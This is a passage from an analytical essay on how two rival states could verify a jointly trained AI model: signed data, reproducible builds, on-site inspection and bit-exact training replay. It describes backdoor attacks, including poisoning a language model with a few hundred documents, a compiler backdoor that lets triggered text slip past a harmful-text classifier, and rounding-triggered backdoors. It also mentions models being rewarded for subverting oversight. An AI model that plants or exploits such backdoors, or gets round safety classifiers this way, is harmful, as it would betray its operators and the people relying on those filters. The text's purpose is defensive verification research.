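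Hashing the seed stopped the NSA from choosing b directly, but the agency could have tried seed after seed until it found a weak curve. People had grounds for suspicion. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds had come from. Solinas said they were hashes of a humorous English sentence that he could no longer remember. Amateurs searched for the sentence, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding it.

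An Anthropic team claimed the bounty in October 2026. The company's AI, Claude, took less than half an hour, according to Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*. It found a pattern in the bits of the published seeds, reconstructed the internal state of the generator that had produced them and ran the generator backwards. The NSA had produced the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, and not from a sentence. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure himself and confirmed the result. The seed for P-256, for instance, is the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

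The discovery limits how much the NSA could have cheated, though it doesn't prove that the agency was honest. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the agency would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The attack that Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Nobody knows why the NSA passed over roughly half of the valid seeds. Antipov adds that the choice of base points, another ingredient of the standard, is still unexplained for four of the five main curves.

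Most experts had always trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography, and Cook thinks it held back adoption. The NSA could have prevented most of this in 1997 by publishing the short program that generated the seeds. Solinas's answer was wrong, though he apparently gave it in good faith.

A and B would have many such numbers in their code. They can derive the ones that only need to be random from the joint seed. Others, such as the size of each training step, need tuning, and a value like 0.000298713 can raise doubts about how someone chose it. They could round these settings to one or two significant digits and record the trials they used to choose them. For anything else, they can count how many options the person who chose it had, as Valsorda did.

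### From reviewed code to running code

A and B can review the training code together and sign its hash, but computers don't run the source code that the reviewers read. A program called a compiler first translates it into machine instructions, which are much harder to read. With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces the same instructions, bit for bit. Programmers have to remove dates, file paths and other incidental details that normally make each build slightly different. Each side can then compile the approved source on its own machines and compare hashes of the resulting programs. If A had secretly added code to its compiled copy, the hashes would differ.

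Matching hashes don't help if both sides use the same corrupt compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His compiler recognised the program that checks passwords and added a backdoor to it. It also recognised its own source code and inserted both changes into any new version of the compiler it built. Thompson could then delete every trace of the attack from the source. A reviewer could read all of the compiler's source code, recompile it and still get a corrupt compiler.

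David A. Wheeler published a partial answer in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose B suspects the compiler C but has its source code. B compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, C₁, should behave exactly like a clean C, although its instructions differ because T translates in its own way. B then uses C₁ to compile the source again, which gives C₂. If C is clean, it also reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source, so C₂ and C should be identical. If C contains Thompson's trick, C₂ lacks it and the files differ. B doesn't have to trust T completely, as long as T does not contain the same trick. A can repeat the test with a different T.

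The test needs the compiler's full source code and a second compiler that can compile it, but parts of Nvidia's software for its AI chips are closed-source. The test also shows only that a compiler matches its source, so the compiler will still pass if A's engineers openly contribute a new optimisation and B's reviewers miss what it really does.

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, built a backdoor into a machine-learning compiler, which turns a finished network into a fast program. One demonstration used a network that flagged harmful text. The compiler added a check for a particular pattern in the spacing between repetitions of the word "and", and text with that pattern passed as harmless. The pattern did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The attack always worked and left other inputs unaffected. Nobody could have found the backdoor in the training data or the original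 weights, because the compiler added it later.

Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor hidden in a model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers reorder sums to save time. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built networks that amplify these differences. Before compilation, the backdoor's trigger did nothing, and four backdoor detectors did not flag the networks. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time across six models and three compilers.

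That attack needs carefully constructed weights, which would be hard to get from a training run whose data and seed both sides had fixed. It would be easier for somebody who could edit the weights afterwards. Both experiments involved compiling models for use, and the models were mostly small, but a compiler also prepares the training code. A and B should therefore fix the compilers and their settings for both training and use, and approve the compiled model as well as the weights.

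Both sides also need the machines to run only what they signed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that secure hardware could restrict a computer to code both sides have approved, but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

### What a signed root is evidence of

Once A and B have both signed the documents, code and settings, either can show that nobody has changed them since. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* claims only that the record is intact, not that anyone trained the model correctly. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) also puts the data and the training procedure under one signed root, so that a verifier can check whether the stated process produced the weights. But it assumes that the same inputs always give the same result.

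A commitment doesn't prove that the documents are harmless. If 250 poisoned documents got past both screening models, they are included under the root, and A and B have agreed to train on them. But the commitment preserves the evidence, so two years later B could run a better screening model over the exact documents the model was meant to learn from. If B found poisoned documents, the signed proposals would show which side had submitted them. If it was A, A could still blame a badly scraped website, but it could not claim that B had added them.

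## What can inspectors inside the data centre see?

Signing the data and code fixes what the model should learn from. A and B also need to know that the machines are using them, and the most direct way to check is to put inspectors from both sides in the data centre. Inspectors can see who comes in, how the machines are connected and which job is running, but they can't see what the model is learning, however long they watch.

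### A day on site

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. To finish 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, A and B would need about 1,700 chips, or about 220 servers of eight chips each. These would fit in a hall that is small by current standards, and a few dozen inspectors could get to know every rack in it.

Guards from both sides stand at each entrance, search everyone and record every device that goes in or out. These checks support the process claim by making it hard to bring in an unapproved machine or dataset, and the identity claim by making it hard to bring in a substitute for the finished file. The searches have to be thorough because 200 gigabytes fits on a portable drive. They don't protect against poison already in the approved data.

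Other inspectors check cables and seals. A seal is a tag or enclosure that is visibly damaged if somebody opens it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing several practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors visit facilities during construction to look for hidden rooms and piping, and they read the logs of their instruments on site while the owner watches. The owner may open a random sample of the instruments to make sure they do nothing unauthorised. In a data centre, inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

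An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened a server since both sides closed it, but it doesn't show what the factory put inside. Baker and his co-authors treat cameras and construction checks only as supplements, because a determined state could get round them. Devices that intercept the traffic between chips could reveal more, if both sides trusted the devices.

A and B could launch jobs through a scheduler (the program that assigns work to machines) that rejects any job not signed by both sides. Before signing, each side's officer compares the hashes of the compiled program, the settings and the data root with the agreed ones. These checks are good evidence that nobody ran an unapproved job through the scheduler, but they don't show that the approved program is harmless or that the chips carried it out faithfully. A job that crashes overnight also needs both signatures again, so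 tired officers will be tempted to sign restarts in advance, which a saboteur could exploit.

Inspectors can watch the job's logs while it runs. The main log records the loss, which is the model's average error on each batch. If the loss falls as expected and the power meter readings are consistent with the log, that supports the process claim a little. But the training software writes the log, so altered software could produce one that looks normal.

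Even an accurate training log would not reveal a careful poisoner. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered over 500,000 steps, one appears about every 2,000 steps, in a batch with some 20,000 other documents. If the model predicts it badly, with a loss of 10 instead of the usual 2, the average loss for the batch rises by 8/20,000, or 0.0004, which nobody would notice among the ordinary fluctuations.

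Inspectors also witness the checkpoints. With 5,000 checkpoints in 100 days, a new one appears about every 29 minutes. Hashing 1.2 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes ten minutes, so the inspectors can keep up. Each side should compute the hash on its own equipment and sign it with the time. After that, nobody can quietly replace the checkpoint. The hashes don't show that approved training led from one checkpoint to the next. To rule out an edit in between, somebody has to rerun that stretch of training.

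### Staff who might talk

Inspectors can question people as well as examine machines. Baker and colleagues describe three ways for a state to learn about cheating from the people involved: whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary espionage. All three take advantage of how hard it is to keep a large group quiet, and AI projects have been large. Published contributor lists include 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models.

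The whistleblower programme is the most detailed of the three. An engineer whose own government watches her computer can't safely send a message, so her employer has to arrange regular visits for relevant staff to a building that the other side secures. All visits last the same amount of time, so their length doesn't reveal who the informant is. During a visit, the engineer might read her employer's declarations about her work, on a screen that neither side's representative can see, and say whether they are true. The programme could offer money or asylum, and pay only for allegations that somebody else can confirm, which discourages invented ones.

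Interviews, by contrast, may catch people who are trying to lie. The two sides agree in advance on a narrow list of questions, to protect unrelated secrets. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. Espionage is the only one of the three methods that a hostile partner can't stop by refusing to cooperate.

These methods could start soon, since they need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people are in on the plot. If each of k accomplices independently has a probability q of talking, the chance that at least one does is

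1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each accomplice independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot, 50 accomplices give a 64 per cent chance of exposure, and three give 6 per cent. A 99 per cent chance, which might be necessary when the prize is control of a rival's AI, would require about 228 accomplices. Assuming independence overstates the chance of exposure, because the organiser will choose the people least likely to talk.

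These methods are better at catching a secret second project than sabotage inside the joint one, because an undeclared data centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers, while poisoning a few hundred documents takes only one or two people. Automation will probably weaken the methods further. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but they admit that people could remove or leave out this behaviour. A's government may well regard a human engineer who takes B's money as a spy, whatever the agreement says.

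### Cold War inspections

American and Soviet inspectors worked under worse suspicion than this, and two of their arrangements are useful comparisons. The first is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure a test. On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded a device in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it. On 14 September the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, while American scientists measured it.

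The Americans' preferred method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the size of the explosion. Both sides also took seismic measurements. They agreed on a detailed verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The protocol let the host fit a device that kept the explosion's electromagnetic pulse from reaching the visitors' recorders, because the pulse could have revealed something about the bomb's design.

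A and B could copy the idea by training a small model in each country and letting the visitors try out their own instruments. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries might develop verification tools that both trust. But the 1988 experiment concerned one physical quantity that the scientists already knew roughly how to measure, while no instrument can measure a model's loyalty.

The other arrangement comes from the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors at a time monitored the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant still assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors measured departing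 vehicles big enough to carry an SS-20, and later began X-raying missiles in their canisters. They could have a canister opened up to eight times a year, but they did not go into the production halls.

That worked because a missile is big and the banned type had different dimensions. A small model's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a clean file and a backdoored one are the same size to the byte. Gate checks would help A and B track equipment, but they wouldn't help them tell a good model from a bad one.

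### Outsiders inside AI companies

The closest thing to on-site inspection of AI today is happening inside American companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block their publications, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

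METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, illustrates how much redaction can remove. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

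OpenAI followed with a narrower programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 16 November) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. METR's part comes closest to supervising a training run. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to relevant checkpoints and monitoring records. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting oversight (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

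Outside assessors at OpenAI work under fairly strict conditions. OpenAI approves the individual assessors from Transluce and decides whether to grant their requests for extra access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet.

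Companies may reasonably impose such terms on invited guests, but B couldn't accept them from a rival. If A approved B's inspectors, it could keep out the best ones. One of the terms bars Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If B could act on an engineer's warning only after A's government had confirmed it, the interviews would be nearly worthless. B would also need the right to halt the run, which none of the published terms described here gives an assessor.

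Redaction is less of a problem between A and B, because both own the data, code and weights, but it would matter to everybody else. A third country deciding whether to use the joint model, for example, might get a report with the best evidence missing, much as the British committee did.

### How open should the site be?

The two governments also have to decide how much information may leave the data centre. Forecasters who sketched a US-China agreement on AI in July 2026 compared four arrangements. Under "total research transparency", the public can see nearly all the code, experiments and documentation. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a secure boundary but can go home, and both governments approve what their reports reveal. Under the strictest arrangement that still allows research, staff and auditors can't leave a sealed site or contact anyone outside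 it. The fourth option bans large-scale AI research.

The forecasters guess that about 67 per cent of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent from a sealed site. They call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. The figure for filtered transparency is high mainly because people can remember a good idea and repeat it outside.

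They still prefer total transparency, because they fear bad decisions by a few badly informed officials more than covert projects using leaked methods. They also argue that a public record of every step of training would practically end the threat of secret loyalties. That seems too optimistic, because even in their most open version, the weights, some of the datasets and some of the training settings stay in a database that no human may view directly. A saboteur would most want to hide something there. Outside experts might spot a suspicious change in the code, but they couldn't read the withheld documents.

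A sealed site has the opposite problem, because B's government would have to accept the word of inspectors who had lived beside A's engineers for months and couldn't send any evidence home. If the inspectors missed something, or A had bribed them, nobody outside could tell. For a joint run, filtered transparency looks like the best fit because B's experts could go home, talk to colleagues and come back with better questions. But if the forecasters are about right, nearly half of the advances would leak.

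### Does inspection defeat itself?

The history of arms control raises a more general worry, that inspectors could use their access to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not seismology, and both governments knew about the risk of spying. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

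Daley thinks AI could make this conflict self-reinforcing. An inspector who checks a data centre also learns how fast the country can assemble computing power and how its best laboratory works. The host therefore restricts access, which leaves some uncertainty. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to that uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspection, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because an AI that can find violations in monitoring data can also extract secrets from it, including from data the host handed over years ago.

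Daley's remedy is to design the monitoring so that the host can check exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The device that blocked the electromagnetic pulse in nuclear tests is a good early example. He says nobody yet knows whether this is possible for AI computing against a hostile state, and he expects it to slow the cycle, not stop it.

Under the agreement in Daley's example, each country trains its own models and declares the large runs. In a joint run, however, B already has the whole model, so its inspectors learn little about it by watching the training. That should mean far fewer disputes over access to the training machines than under an ordinary treaty.

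Some secrets, including know-how, are still exposed. The code records which settings the engineers chose, but not the hundreds of failed attempts from which they learned to choose well. People who work together for 100 days learn a good deal of this from each other, and the side that knows more reveals more. If A withholds its best methods to avoid this, the joint model will be worse than it could have been, and A will have a motive to train a better one alone.

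A's other projects are harder to check. B would have to inspect A's military and commercial data centres, where the two sides share nothing, to make sure that A has no stronger model. Daley's cycle applies there in full, so a joint run moves much of the conflict over secrecy to those data centres instead of ending it.

Both sides also have to keep the weights away from everyone else. If each keeps a copy, a thief only has to get past the side with weaker security. Limiting how fast data can leave the site would help, and the forecasters suggest a cap of about one megabyte a second for their most open arrangement. At that rate, a thief could still send out a 200-gigabyte file in 2.3 days. With a cap of 10 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take about 230 days, and inspectors would still have ample bandwidth for written reports. But sending home a single 1.2-terabyte checkpoint would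 then take almost four years. If B wants to examine checkpoints on its own machines, it will have to carry them out of the building on drives, which the guards are there to prevent.

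## Can each side repeat the training and get the same weights?

Even without tampering, two training runs with the same data, code and seed usually end with different weights, and therefore different hashes, because of the way computers round numbers. If training gave exactly the same bits every time, B wouldn't need to carry checkpoints past the guards. It already has the data, the code and the seed, so it could repeat the training at home and compare hashes with the original run. A match would rule out any edit between one checkpoint and the next.

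### Why the same recipe gives different weights

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a training step contains sums with thousands of terms, and their last digits depend on the order of addition in the same way.

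AI chips split a long sum among thousands of small processing units and combine the partial results. The split depends on the chip model, the number of chips and the batch size. Some programs add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition can change between two runs on the same machine.

Chips can also multiply and add in a single operation, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end. Suppose a chip computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, again with three digits. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the result is zero. If it uses a fused operation, the result is 0.0001. Compilers use the fused version on some hardware but not on others.

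*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further differences. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip. On an Nvidia chip, the random numbers also depend on how the software divides the work. The seed that A and B drew together would therefore not be enough to give them the same starting weights.

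Software libraries add to the problem because they contain several versions of each operation and often pick whichever runs fastest in a quick test. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search for the fastest version on three models of Nvidia chip. The search picked the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the choice for one size in nine.

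The resulting differences can be large. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports training the same 8-billion-parameter model from the same starting point on AMD and Nvidia chips, using the manufacturers' usual fast routines. The two runs' losses differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on source code, and the largest was 20 per cent. Both runs used a 4-bit number format, which is more sensitive to rounding than the 16-bit formats in common use.

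In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained an open model on Google's chips and matched the original on text that neither model had trained on. A close match like this is good enough for most purposes, but it gives B weak evidence, because a backdoor planted with 250 poisoned documents would hardly affect such tests. Donaghy and colleagues raise the same objection to statistical checks such as proof-of-learning.

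### Repeatable on one machine, different on another

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and bitwise reproducible if it gives exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware. A run can therefore be deterministic on A's machines and still never match on B's if B uses different hardware.

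Developers already have good tools for determinism. PyTorch, a popular framework for neural networks, has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Nvidia has made a deterministic version of Megatron Core, its library for training large models. Rhyner and colleagues list it as exactly repeatable from run to run, with only a 2 per cent loss of speed. But the result changes if the number of chips or the division of work changes. If two of A and B's 220 servers broke down and the run continued on the rest, a replay would have to make the same change at the same step.

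The slowdown from deterministic operations varies a good deal. *DASH* (2026) reports that making attention (the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones) deterministic can cut throughput by up to 37.9 per cent, and offers a schedule that makes the slowest part up to 1.28 times faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek used deterministic operations for pre-training, post-training and running the finished model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. DeepSeek did this for debugging and stability, which any large developer also needs, so A and B wouldn't have to fund all of this work themselves.

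If both sides bought the same type of chip, determinism might be enough to give them the same weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that Nvidia cards of the same type, rented from different providers, gave identical outputs when running a finished model. Training involves more operations and far more communication between chips, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. Both sides would also have to trust a single manufacturer, and the US government would have to let B buy the chips.

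### Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters whose training anyone can check. The company pre-trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips in six servers. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint from every 100th step and a hash for every step.

Their method makes each operation add its terms in the same order on every kind of chip and never fuse multiplication with addition. Where chips differ, it limits all of them to what the least capable one does, so Nvidia's chips replace the tiniest numbers with zero because Apple's do. A formula produces each random number from only the seed and the number's position, so the result is the same on every chip.

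The order of the data is fixed too. In most training software, changing the number of chips changes which documents go into which batch. Open-1B avoids this by treating its dataset as one long stream, cut into windows of 4,096 tokens, whose order depends only on the seed and the list of files. The chips take windows in turn, so with 48 chips, the first takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. If a server fails, a different chip may read a given window, but the same training step still uses it. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader with the same property, so this part is already entering standard software.

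An auditor with a single chip can replay a step by doing the work of all 48 chips in turn. For each one, the auditor's program reads the right windows and computes the gradient, which is the direction to shift each weight. It adds each server's gradients in a fixed order and combines the six totals in the same pairs as the original cluster. It then applies the optimiser and compares the hash. The replay works on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, so an auditor who distrusts one manufacturer can use another's hardware.

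Donaghy and colleagues don't give replay times. Going by their training speed on eight chips, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 2.4 years for the whole run. They rely on many volunteers to each certify a few steps, but don't report how many have done so. The paper's best evidence comes from several restarts from earlier checkpoints, which let the team compare the hashes of the repeated steps. Rhyner and colleagues note that the paper reports no replay on a different number of chips, which an outside audit usually involves.

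The main drawback is speed. Standard PyTorch software trained the same model 6.8 times as fast on one server and 5.2 times as fast on six. The gap was smaller on six servers largely because the slow network between them limited the standard software, so A and B shouldn't expect the same improvement on a better network. These figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing included, the standard software was about 6.7 times as fast on six servers.

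To reach even that speed, the team did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers, because their reproducible 16-bit version was 12 times slower than the standard one on a single server. The 8-bit arithmetic affected the model a little, and by the end its loss differed from that of a 16-bit comparison run by about 0.2 (the final loss was 2.6).

A slowdown of 5.2 to 6.8 times would stretch A and B's 100-day run to between 520 and 680 days. To finish in 100 days, they would need about 9,000 to 12,000 chips instead of 1,700. Two governments could afford that for a model this small, but doing the same for a frontier model would be much harder. They would also have to write their own library of operations or get the source code for Gensyn's proprietary one.

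### Exact sums on two makers' chips

CertiSum, published in November 2026, takes much less computation because it is designed to avoid rounding. Without rounding, the order of addition doesn't affect the total, just as a shopkeeper who adds up whole pennies gets the same total in any order, as long as the till has enough digits.

The method relies on MXFP4, a format that stores each value in four bits and gives every block of 32 values a shared scale. Each value is then a small whole number times a common unit. When a chip multiplies two rows of such numbers and adds up the products, it usually keeps the running total to 24 binary digits. Let aₖ and bₖ be the whole numbers in the two rows. If

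|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴,

or about 16.8 million, every partial total fits, whatever the order. Checking this directly would take as long as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead records a few statistics for each row, such as its largest value and the sum of its values' sizes, and uses them to calculate an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, it keeps the chip's fast answer. If not, it tries tighter limits and then recalculates the answer exactly. On web text, 24 digits were enough for 99.2 per cent of the results.

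Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200. They used one chip and then four on each platform, and repeated the test on web text and source code. The losses were identical to the last bit at every step, and so were the hashes of the final weights and optimiser state. In a second test, on AMD chips only, they changed the number of chips or the division of work every 40 steps. The run still matched one that stayed on a single chip.

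With CertiSum's exact sums, each training step took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer at larger input sizes, and up to 77.3 per cent longer at smaller ones, than inexact training in the same 4-bit format. The researchers measured this only on AMD chips. If A and B's run would otherwise take 100 days in that format, it would take roughly 112 to 160 days with CertiSum at the larger input sizes. At those sizes CertiSum was usually faster than ordinary 16-bit training, so two governments that accepted the 4-bit format might barely notice the slowdown.

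However, the test was tiny. Its 200 steps of 4,096 tokens covered about 820,000 tokens, while one of A and B's segments has 2 billion. The researchers used at most four chips and started from a model that was already trained. They also proved that the results must match under certain conditions, which makes the method more likely to work in a longer run. But one condition is that every chip and every remaining operation behaves as described, and there are many more opportunities for an exception with 1,700 chips running for months.

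Neither experiment included a Chinese accelerator. Open-1B supports Nvidia and Apple chips and ordinary processors, while CertiSum covers AMD and Nvidia. This is a serious gap, because the United States restricts China's access to advanced American chips. Huawei's Ascend chips have their own library of operations, compiler and software for communication between chips, as *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes. Somebody would have to rebuild the reproducible operations for Ascend and test them against an American chip. B could use ordinary processors instead, but only for very small checks, because one segment would take about 38 years at a trillion operations a second.

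### How much of the run to replay

If training is reproducible, B can start from any checkpoint, replay the next 100 steps and compare the result with the following checkpoint. A server with eight chips would need about 4.3 days to replay each 100-step segment at normal speed. Once the checkpoints exist, the segments don't depend on each other, so B can spread them over as many servers as it has.

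Replaying only a random sample would be cheaper. If B replays a fraction f of the 5,000 segments and A has altered k of them, the chance that B catches at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share replayed | 1 altered segment | 10 altered segments | 50 altered segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 per cent | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 50 per cent | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
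| 99 per cent | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A chooses how often to interfere, and once may be enough. Checking a tenth of the segments would probably catch A if it had to interfere 50 times, but could easily miss a single change. A segment contains about 2 million documents, so it could hold all 250 poisoned documents, or even half a million. Going by Souly and colleagues' results, A probably wouldn't have to spread the poisoned documents across segments. A could also edit the weights directly between two steps.

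B should choose the sample only after both sides have signed the hashes of all the checkpoints, or A could alter a segment it knew B would skip. B might also replay all of the last few hundred segments, since poison there has the least time to fade. But if A expects this, it can interfere earlier and use somewhat more poison.

A 10 per cent chance of detection might deter petty cheating, but not an attempt to control B's AI. B needs to be nearly certain of detecting such an attempt, and if only one segment might have been altered, B has to replay essentially the whole run. Full replay doubles the computation, so B should plan from the outset for a second complete run.

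### Training the model twice at once

If A and B are going to pay for two runs anyway, they could do them at the same time. Each would train on its own cluster, in its own country, from the same signed data, code and seed. After every step, each would hash its weights and optimiser state and compare the hash with the other side's. This design is inferred from Open-1B and CertiSum, but neither paper proposes it.

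The main attraction for B is that its own machines would produce its weights and nobody else would handle them, so A would have no chance to replace the file or alter a segment. Comparing hashes would let both sides confirm that they had made the same model, and detect an error on either cluster within a step or so (about 17 seconds). This would need very little bandwidth, since a hash is 32 bytes and 500,000 of them come to 16 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the finished file.

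The two sides should exchange these hashes by commit and reveal, as they did with the numbers for the seed. Otherwise, A could train something else and repeat whatever hashes B reported. If each of the 220 servers hashes its share of the 1.2-terabyte state at 2 gigabytes a second, hashing takes nearly 3 seconds per step, or about 16 per cent of the running time. The two sides could cut that to under 2 per cent by hashing and comparing only every ten steps.

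Both governments would need a large enough cluster, and the slower cluster would limit how fast they could proceed. If A used American chips and B Chinese ones, the two kinds of chip would have to produce identical arithmetic results, which nobody has yet shown they can do. Using identical chips would avoid this problem, but a flaw built into all of them could affect both runs in the same way, and the hashes would still match.

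A single supervised run has its own advantages, since the two sides can pool their chips and inspectors can watch all of it. With separate clusters, each side loses most of its view of the other's machines. That matters less for the joint model, since neither side depends on the other's copy, but A could more easily divert some of its cluster to a secret project.

### Text the model writes for itself

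In reinforcement learning, the model trains on recordings of its own attempts at tasks, called rollouts. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last bit can change which one the model picks. The rest of the rollout then differs, so the model trains on different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how models give different answers to the same question even when they always choose the most probable token. The laboratory traced this mainly to batch size, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds numbers. Rhyner and colleagues found that processing questions in groups of four instead of one at a time changed 3 of 32 answers with ordinary deterministic software and none with CertiSum.

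Developers have made reinforcement learning exactly repeatable for small models. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, got the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them to match bit for bit on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating a whole experiment exactly with a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

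A and B could also save every rollout and replay only the weight updates. This is faster because generating text one token at a time is slow. But B can't tell from the saved file alone whether the model wrote the text, and A could slip in a rollout of its own, which would amount to a poisoned document. To check for this, B could run the saved text through the checkpoint that supposedly wrote it, which gives the probabilities for every token in one pass. If the random draws came from the agreed seed, B could then confirm that each token was the one the model would have picked. B's probabilities have to match the original ones exactly to avoid false alarms.

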